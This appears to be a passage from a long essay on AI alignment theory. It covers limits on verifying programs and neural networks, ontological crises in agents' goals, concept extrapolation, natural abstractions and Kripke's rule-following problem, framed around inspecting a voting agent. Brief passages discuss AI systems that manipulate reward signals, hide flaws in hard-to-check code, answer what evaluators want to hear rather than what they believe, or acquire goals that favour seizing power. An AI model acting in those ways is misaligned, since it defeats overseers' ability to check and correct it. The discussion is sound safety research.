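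He also considers inspectors who give up on a general test and look for a proof in some fixed formal system. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some truths, including its own consistency. A program could go through all the proofs in the inspectors' system and open the safe if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the system is consistent, the safe stays closed, but the inspectors cannot prove this within the system. They could prove it in a stronger system, but a program that searches the stronger system's proofs would raise the same problem.

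### Agents that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's other main result concerns programs that change their own code. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns the code of any program into the code of its next version. The new version's behaviour must depend only on the old version's behaviour, not on the details of its code. The rule must also turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A program that never produces output must count as unsafe, and its next version must be unsafe too.

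Under these conditions, whether the next rewrite preserves a program's safety status is a non-trivial semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program. The condition about silent programs is odd, since a program that does nothing never opens the safe, but it isn't essential. The same proof works whenever the rule preserves the status of some programs and changes that of others.

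From this he concludes that lasting certification is available only for systems that have stopped evolving, meaning that what they compute no longer changes. He identifies such systems with narrow AI. The conclusion does not follow, as a small example shows. Take programs that receive a whole number and output another, and let the rule produce each new version by adding 1 to every output. Call a program safe if it always produces an output and never outputs 13. All of his conditions hold. For example, a program that always outputs 12 is safe, but its next version is not. Now start with a program that always outputs 14. The next version always outputs 15, the one after that always outputs 16, and so on. What the program computes never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that no version will output 13.

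A theorem about all programs thus doesn't rule out proofs about particular ones. Gumbau Mezquita could answer that a program that adds 1 is not a general intelligence, and that he is concerned with systems that can rewrite themselves without restriction. But being general is a separate property from changing. The program that adds 1 changes forever without being general, while an interpreter, which runs any program it receives as input, can do whatever a computer can do and yet always computes the same function. Similarly, the function F that describes a learning agent already includes everything its later versions will do. A proof about F would cover all those versions, although it might be very hard to find.

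Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem need not apply if designers restrict an agent to a fixed set of permitted rewrites, which would reduce the agent's capacity to improve. The negotiators might consider that a reasonable condition for admission.

They might instead ask a second AI to supervise the first. He objects that a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be general, so it would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. This assumes that the supervisor has to work out the agent's behaviour for itself. If the agent must supply a proof that each action is safe, the supervisor only has to check the proof, and he accepts that this can be quick. But the agent then has to forgo many safe actions because it can't prove them safe or the proofs would be too long.

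### How hard neural networks are to check

Großmann supports his scepticism about general guarantees partly by citing Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026), which applies results of this kind to neural networks. Checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, in which the input passes once through a fixed series of layers. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

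The difficulty comes from the number of cases. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units, the output is a linear function of the input. An inspector can easily check one pattern, but 300 units allow up to 2<sup>300</sup> patterns, as many as there are histories of 300 yes-or-no observations.

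Agarwal uses Rice's theorem to show that the problem is undecidable for Turing-complete architectures, which can carry out any computation given enough memory. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are Turing-complete under certain idealised conditions. Deployed models can take in only a limited amount of text at once and calculate with limited precision, so Agarwal places them under the NP-hardness result instead. Even a decidable problem can be impractical to solve. Großmann cites a 2026 proof that checking even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

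Agarwal combines these results into a trilemma. A checker is *sound* if it never certifies a misaligned system, *complete* if it certifies every aligned one, and *tractable* if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. No checker can have all three properties, but for each pair of them there is a checker that has both.

Part of the argument applies only to checkers that try out inputs. In Agarwal's example, a classifier outputs 1 for every number above a threshold θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Two classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different outputs only for inputs between those numbers, so a checker that tries no input in that interval cannot tell them apart. But the threshold is part of each classifier's code, so anyone who reads the code can see whether it is above 0.05. Santos-Grueiro's theorem about records of conduct also describes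 a limit on testing, and inspectors who have the code can sometimes get around both limits.

Agarwal also tested a sound and tractable checker on a small network with 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. The checker certified parts covering up to 49% of the region, but its results were inconclusive for parts covering 64% or more. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002. This may be partly because the network didn't have the property everywhere, since it was correct on only 95% of a grid of test points.

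### Choosing programs that are easy to check

The negotiators can do without completeness. They could admit only agents that a sound checker certifies, which would give designers a strong reason to write programs the checker can handle. Software engineers already work this way. Many programming languages have a type checker, which rejects any program that might, for example, try to multiply a number by a name. It also rejects some programs that would never do so, and programmers rewrite these until they pass. Automatic tools have also proved that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish, though no tool could determine this for every program. Rice's theorem does not rule out such proofs, because a proof about one program can cover infinitely many inputs.

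This is a good answer for an agent that nobody has built yet, but if the equal-say agent already exists as a large neural network, its designers may have no proof to offer, and the negotiators would have to turn it away along with the cheats. Großmann acknowledges that the hardness results are about the worst case and that many restricted systems may be easy to check, but he considers the worst case appropriate for anyone who wants a general guarantee. The negotiators want a guarantee only about the agents they admit, but they can't assume that those agents are typical. An agent with something to hide could choose code that is hard to check, so the negotiators should treat a failure to certify it as a reason to refuse it.

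### Undecidable questions still have answers

These theorems don't make an agent's future conduct indeterminate. If one checker always answers "yes" and another always answers "no", one of them is right about whether a given program with fixed inputs will ever strike a voter off the register. The difficulty is knowing which. The proofs themselves depend on there being a right answer, because Turing's argument shows that any checker that always gives a verdict is wrong about some program.

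Undecidability may not arise for the 300 copies. If the inspectors can describe the community exactly, and the agent must reach its verdict within a set number of steps, they can run the agent on that description and see how it counts the votes. The theorems matter when the inspectors ask about an unlimited range of situations or unlimited time, such as whether the agent will ever deny someone a vote.

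The theorems also apply only to exact questions. Rice's theorem concerns properties that every program either has or lacks, and Melo and colleagues assume a judge that returns True or False for every output. Nobody has written a judge for "every person has an equal say" that covers minds able to copy themselves. If there is no fact about how many persons the copies are, even a checker with unlimited time and memory could not determine the number.

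## What happens to a value when the agent's picture of the world changes

The equal-say agent's goal uses the concept "person", which belongs to an ontology the agent may one day replace. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls it an *ontological crisis* when an agent adopts a better description of the world and its old goal has no clear meaning in the new terms.

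In his example, an agent knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. The agent then learns quantum theory, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them at all. Before it can plan, it has to work out which quantum states count as having the right temperature.

### Translating a goal

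De Blanc studies the problem in models small enough to calculate with. In each model, the world is in one of a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent observes something. For each action x, a matrix T<sup>x</sup> gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state.

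The agent's utility function U gives a number to each state of its old model, with higher numbers for better states. When the agent switches to a new model, it needs a map φ from new states to old ones. It can then evaluate a new state s by finding the old state that corresponds to s and looking up its utility:

(U∘φ)(s) = U(φ(s))

Since the correspondence may be uncertain, φ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and the agent averages U over that distribution.

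De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled their states. If the models are identical in structure, φ should pair each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to doing so. He expects the old and new models to be fairly similar because both describe the same reality.

To find φ, he also looks for a map in the other direction, which he calls φ<sup>−1</sup> although it need not be a true inverse. Each model should be able to stand in for the other. If the agent starts from a new state, translates it into the old model, predicts there what an action will do and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also lead it to expect the same observations. De Blanc chooses the pair of maps that makes this sum as small as possible, where the subscripts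 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models:

Σ<sub>x</sub> D(T<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup> ‖ φ<sup>−1</sup>T<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup>φ) + D(A<sub>1</sub> ‖ A<sub>0</sub>φ) + Σ<sub>x</sub> D(T<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup> ‖ φT<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup>φ<sup>−1</sup>) + D(A<sub>0</sub> ‖ A<sub>1</sub>φ<sup>−1</sup>)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution does as a substitute for another. It is zero when they are identical. Each column of a matrix is a distribution, and D adds up the divergences of all the columns. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in both observation terms, which makes the sizes of the matrices incompatible. The version here follows his description in words.)

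### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A computer search from ten random starting points found several candidate maps, of which this was the best:

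| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column gives the probability that a new square corresponds to each old square. The new end squares match the old end squares, while the new middle square is split almost evenly between the two old interior squares.

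The agent in de Blanc's example wants to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for old square 4 and 0 for the others. The new squares then get the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, shown in the bottom row of the table. The agent should go to the new right end, as almost anyone would expect.

Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand on the third square. De Blanc does not discuss this case, but the result follows from his published matrix. U is 1 for old square 3 and 0 for the others, so the new squares get the values 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The agent will walk to new square 4 and stay there.

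It is not clear that the goal meant this. The old third square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, new square 3 is two steps from the left and new square 4 is one step from the right. A programmer who wanted the agent under a lamp two steps from the left would have stored the same four numbers, 0, 0, 1, 0, as one who wanted it within one step of a door on the right. Inspectors could not tell from the numbers which programmer had written them.

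The method chooses square 4 because it matches interior squares by their distance from the nearer end, which is what the agent's observations make easiest to predict. That distance has nothing to do with why anyone wanted the agent on the third square, and De Blanc's first condition rules out using that reason unless it shows up in the structure of the models. The value 0.496 is also odd, because it reflects doubt about whether new square 3 is the old third square, yet the agent treats it as if standing there would be about half as good.

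The programmer could have avoided the ambiguity by writing "two steps from the left end", which would work for a corridor of any length. But a programmer can only remove the ambiguities they think of, and this wording would fail if the corridor turned out to be a ring with no ends.

De Blanc suggests that programmers could specify a family of ontologies and translate the utility function into each of them before switching the agent on. Inspectors could then read every translation. But the family would have to include the ontology the agent eventually adopts, and he concedes that his method is ad hoc and too slow for large models.

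Most changes to an agent's model of the world are harmless. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) separates the form of a goal from its meaning, as linguists do with sentences. A reward of 7 means nothing alone. A set of rewards gets its meaning from how it ranks *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions. A driver who leaves every bike path out of a mental map of the town can still rank all driving routes the same way, so the simpler map preserves the meaning of the driver's goal.

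This test works when there is already a ranking to preserve. The old goal ranked the squares of a four-square corridor, and the question is how to extend that ranking to five. An agent can easily satisfy one form of a goal without satisfying another. Abel and Ho describe eating out less and cooking at home more as similar goals that may suit different kinds of planning, but someone who discovers food delivery can eat out less without cooking at all.

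### What "water" refers to

What a value is about can also depend on the world outside the agent. In his 1975 essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H<sub>2</sub>O. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts when they said "water". Putnam argues that the first was still talking about H<sub>2</sub>O and the second about XYZ, because each meant the liquid around them, and nothing in their heads determined which liquid that was.

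On Putnam's view, an agent's code doesn't settle what the agent values, just as what is in a speaker's head doesn't settle what the speaker's words mean. If an agent that values lakes full of water ran on both planets, its code would be the same on each, but the two agents would value different liquids. If the Earth agent later moved to Twin Earth and filled the lakes there with XYZ, it would be making a mistake about its own value.

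The code alone doesn't settle what a word in the agent's values refers to, but there is a definite answer, which inspectors can find by studying where the agent learned the word as well as what is in its memory. Putnam's view also explains how a value can survive a change of theory. People in 1750 and modern chemists can care about the same liquid, water, even though they have very different beliefs about what it is.

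The surroundings settle what the word refers to only if the things people first applied it to share a single underlying nature. Putnam mentions jade, which turned out to be two different minerals. "Person" may be a harder case, because the equal-say agent cannot work out from "the same kind of thing as these" whether to count bodies or streams of memory.

Some philosophers reply that the head does contain a rule, such as "the clear, drinkable liquid that fills the lakes around here". This rule picks out H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Inspectors could find such a rule in the code, and would then need only the facts about the surroundings to work out what it refers to. The reply is a good one for water, but the rule may be as ambiguous as "the third square" when the agent applies it somewhere new.

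Even when a term is defined in formal logic, what it refers to can be indeterminate. Barton et al. (2025) find this in *Meaning Holism and Indeterminacy of Reference in Ontologies (Extended Abstract)*, which examines the formal vocabularies that computer scientists build, where logical statements give each term its meaning. They also find that tying the terms to natural language reduces the indeterminacy but does not fully control it.

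### Goals about observations

An agent might avoid ontological crises by having goals about only its own observations, which stay the same whatever theory it uses to explain them. De Blanc gives the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which tries to maximise the numbers that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

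People also care about things they never observe. *The Pointers Problem*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical AI that learns what someone wants by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. If the pictures of one world don't show a genocide taking place there, the person may rank that world as highly as one without a genocide, although they would certainly prefer the one without.

It is hard to make sure that a trained system is aiming at the right thing when that thing can't be observed. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. The reports do not measure sunshine, so the developers can't directly check the AI's answers about it. The AI might learn to say what it believes about the sunshine, or what its evaluators would judge to be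 true. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that uses only feedback on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Their theorem does not cover strategies that also examine the agent's internals.

Even goals about observations can become unclear. De Blanc assumes that an agent's sensors stay the same and leaves open what to do when someone replaces them. An agent that looks after a galaxy will replace its sensors many times, and each time it will need a map from the new readings to the old ones.

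### Extending a concept

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who co-founded the company Aligned AI, thinks agents should learn to extend their concepts sensibly when the old ones break down. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he calls the breakdown *model splintering* and the repair *concept extrapolation*. He sees a continuum from a car painted a new colour to a revolution in physics. The painted car is obviously still a car, but after an extreme change of ontology it may be very unclear what to do.

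Armstrong thinks that a concept can have one correct extension, several, or none. Inertial mass had only one real successor when relativity replaced Newton's physics. The old idea of temperature has at least two: the physicist's definition, which relates energy to entropy, and the neuroscientist's account of how hot or cold things feel. He thinks that the ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successors in modern physics, although some predictions based on them are still correct, such as the prediction that a rock thrown into a pond will sink.

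Even if quantum physics gives De Blanc's agent a good definition of temperature, the agent must therefore still decide whether to use it. It should if its designers wanted a precise physical quantity, but if they wanted the people in the room to feel warm, it may need to consider humidity, draughts and nerves instead.

The choices an agent will have to make can also depend on what it sees later. Armstrong describes training images that each show two handwritten digits, one above the other. Pairs of zeros have the label "zero" and pairs of ones have the label "one". If the system later sees many pictures with a zero above a one, it has to choose whether the label refers to the top digit or the bottom one. If it sees shapes that join the left half of a zero to the right half of a one, it has to choose which half determines the label. Inspectors who examined the system after training would not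 know which of these questions to ask, because these readings and many others fit its training equally well.

Robots have similar trouble with much smaller changes. *GIFT* (2026) notes that a reward function learned from demonstrations with a paintbrush may give arbitrary values to situations involving modelling clay, even when the clay has the same role in the task. It proposes basing the reward on what the human was trying to achieve. This makes sense for clay, because a person who wants the robot to handle art supplies has an aim that already covers both objects. It would not help if nobody had an aim that covered the new object.

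When several extensions are reasonable, Armstrong suggests compromising by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the candidate values. Each candidate then has diminishing returns, and the agent never abandons any of them completely. He calls this a placeholder for a method that nobody has yet fully worked out.

Armstrong's rule gives a different answer from de Blanc's in the corridor. Let p be the fraction of time the agent spends on new square 3, with the rest spent on new square 4. De Blanc's translated goal is worth 0.496p + (1 − p), which is highest when p = 0, so the agent always stands on new square 4. Armstrong's rule maximises log p + log(1 − p), which is highest when p = ½, so the agent divides its time equally. Both procedures are reasonable, and inspectors could read either in the agent's code and predict what it would do, but the choice between them is a further decision about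 what the goal should mean.

The compromise fails when the candidates are direct opposites. Armstrong's example is a value that favours extreme suffering, which has almost nothing in common with one that favours human happiness. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggests a stranger case, in which someone wants a high bank balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Armstrong would ignore such sudden reversals unless the person's behaviour suggests them, much as scientists ignore the possibility that a law of nature will reverse next Tuesday. This is sensible, but it does not help with the third square, because counting from the left and counting from the right are both ordinary.

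Armstrong is cautiously optimistic about extending moral concepts. He sees a fairly straight line from the declaration that all men are created equal to votes for women, although its writers did not intend it. He also thinks human rights have been fairly easy to extend because it is usually clear who is human, and that they would have been much harder to extend if Neanderthals were still around. He mentions the option of not creating beings that would undermine the principle. The negotiators could do this by agreeing not to make copies. They could not protect a value from new physics in the same way, because they can't choose the laws of physics.

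### Concepts that different minds share

Translation would be a much less serious problem if all capable minds ended up with roughly the same concepts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, sets out this *natural abstraction hypothesis* in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He expects many kinds of minds to converge on similar abstractions, mostly the ones humans use. He thinks these come from the small amount of information about any part of the world that still matters far away. For example, the exact motion of each molecule in a gear has no noticeable effect at a distance, but the gear's speed of rotation affects the whole machine.

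If Wentworth is right, human values are fairly safe from revolutions in physics. People care about trees, windows and trousers, not quantum fields, and trees and windows did not disappear when physicists discovered those fields. Wentworth also points out that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are so many ways to sort images into apples and non-apples that the baby must already have some idea of what sorts of things have names.

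*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives exact conditions under which a concept is sure to translate. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. Each explains the connection between these parts with a hidden variable, such that once the variable is known, X<sub>1</sub> gives no further information about X<sub>2</sub>. The paper calls this *mediation*. Alice wants to be certain that anyone who knows Bob's variable can work out hers, whichever variable he has chosen.

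They prove that she can be certain only if her variable also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that X<sub>1</sub> alone determines it, and so does X<sub>2</sub> alone. Bob could use either X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub> as his variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from each. They also prove the converse, that mediation and redundancy together are sufficient.

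Temperature passes the test for a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about a distant one. De Blanc's agent may therefore be better off than it seems, because its concept of temperature, at least as a physical quantity, should still apply after it learns quantum theory, though its concept of atoms may not.

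The conditions do not need to hold perfectly. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side was more common in each. The two batches almost always agree, unless the coin is close to fair. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about which side was more common, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

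These guarantees have two limits that matter to the negotiators. Concepts that meet the conditions do not always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell say. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* accepts that a human and a neural network could in principle have ontologies so different that no faithful map between them exists, though its author does not expect this. Today's networks do seem to contain many human concepts, which is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because these networks learned from text and pictures that humans made.

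The theorem also assumes that the old and new models agree about X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, but the two models of the corridor do not. In the old model, the agent gets from the left end to the right end in three steps, and in the new one it takes four. A concept that translates perfectly between two theories of the same facts may still fail when the facts turn out to be different, or when new kinds of things come into existence. For example, a person's memories are usually enough to identify that person's body, but they would not be if a thousand copies shared the same memories.

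### Whether simple values are exempt

Very simple values might seem to avoid these difficulties. An agent that wants as much energy as possible does not need to know what a person is. Armstrong makes a similar point in the AXRP interview, saying that extrapolation is easiest when the concept is already part of fundamental reality and its messier versions are approximations. Physics has been a favorable case because its underlying laws turned out to be surprisingly simple.

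A simple concept is safe only if it belongs to the theory that turns out to be right. A nineteenth-century agent that wanted to fill space with as much ether as possible would have had a very simple value, but Einstein's physics has no ether for that value to apply to. Even energy is not completely safe. Armstrong names it as a possible exception to the easy cases because of general relativity. That theory provides no generally accepted total for the energy of an expanding universe, so an agent that wanted to maximise the total would have to choose how to define it.

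The same applies to simple values about ordinary objects. Armstrong recalls an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which an agent wants more diamonds. The concept of a diamond can be extended across the whole future in many ways, and Armstrong would start from the circumstances in which people first collected diamonds. This settles the cases a jeweller would meet, but it may not settle whether the agent should count a carbon crystal made from antimatter, which would be just as hard and transparent but would explode on contact with ordinary matter.

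How well a value survives seems to depend less on its simplicity than on whether its terms refer to something that later theories still include. Human comfort is a complex value, but it has survived every revolution in physics so far. People kept wanting warm rooms when scientists thought heat was a fluid, when they decided it was the motion of atoms, and when they revised their ideas about atoms.

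Simple values give inspectors fewer terms to worry about, which is an advantage in the negotiation but not a reason to prefer them. An agent that wants only to maximise suffering may be easier to understand than one that wants people to flourish, but the negotiators would still be right to exclude it.

Complex values may also become simpler over time. *Value systematization*, another forum post, describes an agent that learns to represent its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, an agent that cares about honesty, kindness and keeping promises might decide that all three were ways of making people happy. The new value would be easier to carry into a new ontology. But the inspectors had approved of the old ones, and the agent might now break a promise whenever that made people happier. The post describes this process as the most plausible way for advanced AI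 to acquire far-reaching goals that give it a reason to seize power.

### Whether new understanding brings new values

An agent that never learned anything new would avoid ontological crises, but it would not be very capable. In his 2022 essay *does novel understanding imply novel agency values*, Benson-Tilsen asks whether a mind can gain a lot of understanding and still keep its values. He gives several reasons to doubt it. A utility function applies to a set of possible worlds, and the worlds an agent can conceive of depend on its language, by which he means all of its concepts. When the agent absorbs a new idea, its language changes, and there may be several equally good ways to translate its old values into the new one.

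New ideas can also influence an agent in ways that are hard to check. The parts of a mind that use an idea often don't understand it, so they have to trust the part that does. They could rederive the idea independently, as a student might derive the laws of electric circuits, but this takes a lot of work and may miss free choices in the idea.

He concludes that an agent that gains a lot of understanding must either integrate it completely, which shifts the agent's values, or keep it separate, which leaves something else in the mind to develop and apply it. That other part may have aims that conflict with the agent's own. His argument works best for ideas that need a mind to interpret them. It seems weaker for the fifth square of a corridor, which an agent can add to its map without acquiring rival aims, although it still has to translate its goal.

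The essay raises, but does not answer, the objection that nothing obviously forces an agent to have opinions about all the possibilities it discovers. The agent could keep its values in the old language and use its new understanding only when the consequences have a clear meaning in the old terms. An agent with de Blanc's original goal would then walk to the right end of the longer corridor, because "right end" means the same as before, while an agent that wanted the third square would have to stop and ask someone.

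The negotiators could make this a condition of admission, and they could check the code for it more easily than they could check every future translation. The agent would still need a test for whether a meaning is clear, and de Blanc's map wrongly makes new square 4 look like a clear case. The agent would also need someone to ask, who would decide what counts as a faithful translation and what counts as value drift. An agent that refused to act on any idea its first inspectors could not have expressed would become less useful as the world became less like the one they knew.

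## Which answer to a new case counts as correct

An agent that asks whether it has translated its value faithfully needs someone who knows what would count as faithful. Suppose the equal-say agent doesn't ask. Its inspectors know its whole history and have run it on an exact description of the community with the 300 copies. It counted 700 votes to 600 and declared that the proposal had passed. The inspectors know what the agent does, but they may still disagree about whether it has given every person an equal say.

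Two rules fit everything the agent did before it met the copies. The *mind rule* gives each mind one vote, while the *lineage rule* gives one vote to each original mind and all its copies together. Humans never divide, so the two rules give the same result in every human election. In this community, the proposal passes by 700 to 600 under the mind rule and fails by 600 to 400 under the lineage rule. If the agent's value was the lineage rule all along, it has just made a mistake.

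### Plus and quus

Kripke posed the hardest form of this kind of question by asking it about arithmetic. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes, he presented the argument as the one that struck him when he read Wittgenstein, so it can be good even if Wittgenstein meant something else.

Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. Kripke's sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

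x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit both functions. If she meant quus and wants to go on using the word as before, she should now answer 5. The sceptic accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125 but disputes that "plus" meant the sum.

Saying that the speaker learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of stones, pushing them together and counting the result, does not answer the sceptic. She has also counted only finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can ask the same question about "count", and about any further rule for interpreting the first one.

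The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two conditions that Kripke places on an answer to his skeptic. The fact a speaker cites must pick out addition for every pair of numbers, including pairs she will never encounter. It must also show what she *should* answer when given a sum, not merely what she will answer. Philosophers mostly accept the first condition and argue about the second.

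### Faults in a machine

An agent's published code doesn't satisfy the sceptic, even though it already determines an output for every input and so seems to leave the agent better placed than a person. Kripke considers a reply of this kind, on which "plus" means whatever function a suitable machine computes, and Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, explains the problem with it. A computer that answers 125 may be a working adding machine or a broken quadding machine, and one that answers 5 may be a working quadding machine or a broken adding machine. We can't determine which from its behaviour alone. It doesn't help to ask what the computer would have answered if it hadn't malfunctioned, because we would first have to know which answers are malfunctions.

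Looking inside the machine doesn't remove the difficulty. A memory chip that flips a bit whenever it gets hot still obeys the laws of physics. We call the flipped bit a fault because we compare the chip with the program someone meant it to run, and a complete physical description of the chip doesn't include what anyone meant. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler, who criticises the argument, describes the alleged problem as circularity: we can't say that a physical system computes a particular function over infinitely many inputs without already assuming which function it is supposed to compute. Kripke returned to the subject in a 1984 lecture, and *Kripke on functionalism* (2016) sets out his largely unpublished views from a transcript.

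Some philosophers think we can learn more than this from the physical facts. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* argues that a physical system must meet very strong constraints before it implements a given automaton, an abstract machine that moves between states by fixed rules. If so, inspectors could rule out most claims about which program a machine is running. That would help with the hot chip, but not with a programming error. A machine can perfectly implement a program whose author forgot to carry the one, and it will then output 28 for 19 + 19.

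The inspectors likewise disagree about the equal-say agent's program, not its hardware. Their specification covers only human voters, so it doesn't settle whether counting 700 votes to 600 is an error.

Language models are a real example of machines that compute something like quus. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, found that models trained on addition were almost always right when the numbers were of the same length as those in their training data, but that their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research extended the range, some considerably, but accuracy still collapsed beyond it. The weights compute a function that matches addition for short numbers and differs from it for long ones, and we call the differing answers wrong because we know what addition requires.

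### One policy, many combinations of values and errors

A mathematical result supports a similar point about values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) consider an AI that tries to infer what a human wants from their behavior. They assume the AI knows the human's entire policy π, so it would learn nothing more by watching.

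They divide whatever produces the agent's policy π into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. The pair (p, R) explains the policy if p(R) = π. Every reward function is part of some pair that explains the policy, because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward function it is given.

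Suppose the equal-say agent can either give each copy a vote or make the copies share one vote with their original. The following two agents always make the same choice:

| What the agent values | Each copy votes | Copies share a vote | How it chooses | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 0 | Highest value | Each copy votes |
| −R | −1 | 0 | Lowest value | Each copy votes |

The first agent wants each copy to vote and gets what it wants. The second would prefer the copies to share a vote, but it is so perverse that it always picks the option it likes least. More generally, let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p treats its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

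(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Both pairs explain the policy in every possible situation, whereas Santos-Grueiro's rival hypotheses about an agent differ in situations that nobody has tested. The choice between the pairs still matters when helping the agent, because a helper who believed the second would try to reverse all the agent's decisions. Mindermann and Armstrong also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

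Scientists usually reject perverse hypotheses because simpler ones explain the same data. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only a couple of minus signs, so the shortest programs for the two pairs are almost the same length.

Other strange explanations do even better. One combines a planner that always produces the policy π with a reward of zero for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, so the agent never makes a mistake. A short program can construct either explanation from the policy. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy.

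A sensible account of a human being has to contain much more than an account on which people want to do exactly what they do, or one on which they want nothing. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates people's tastes from this bias must specify how strong the bias is in each case. A preference for simplicity therefore favours either of the other accounts over the sensible one.

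These results depend on the programming language, since one can invent a language in which any chosen hypothesis is very short. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a language that can express operations such as negation briefly. They argue only informally that a sensible account is longer than the strange ones. For an artificial agent that efficiently maximises a simple reward function, the sensible account might be just as short, but it wouldn't be noticeably shorter, so one still couldn't identify it by its simplicity.

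They conclude that anyone who infers values from conduct needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about what agents are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of these, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

### Whether reading the code escapes the result

The theorem assumes that the observer knows only the policy, but the negotiators have the code, which rules out many explanations that the policy alone leaves open. Suppose the code contains a table of values and a search that consults it. The inspectors can see that the planner uses the table, and they can change the numbers in a test copy and watch its choices change. This rules out the planner that always produces π. If the search looks many steps ahead, the code also rules out a planner that considers only the next action.

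This doesn't rule out an interpretation with the signs reversed. Suppose the table contains −1 and 0 and the search picks the lowest number. The numbers may measure how good each option is by the agent's values, in which case the agent always chooses the worst option. Or they may measure how bad each option is, in which case it always chooses the best. Both interpretations predict the same behaviour whatever numbers the inspectors put in the table. We choose the second because we assume that an agent wants what its search aims at, which is an excellent assumption but not one we get from the code.

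In a harder case, the inspectors find a routine that removes voters from the register after twenty years of silence. Among human beings, it removed people who had almost certainly died. In the new community, it removes members who have paused for fifty years. Removing them is a mistake if the routine was only a convenient way to detect deaths, but not if being active is part of what the agent means by a person with a say. The code shows exactly what the routine does, but may not show whether it belongs to the planner or to the reward. In a neural network, there may be no separate table or routine to classify.

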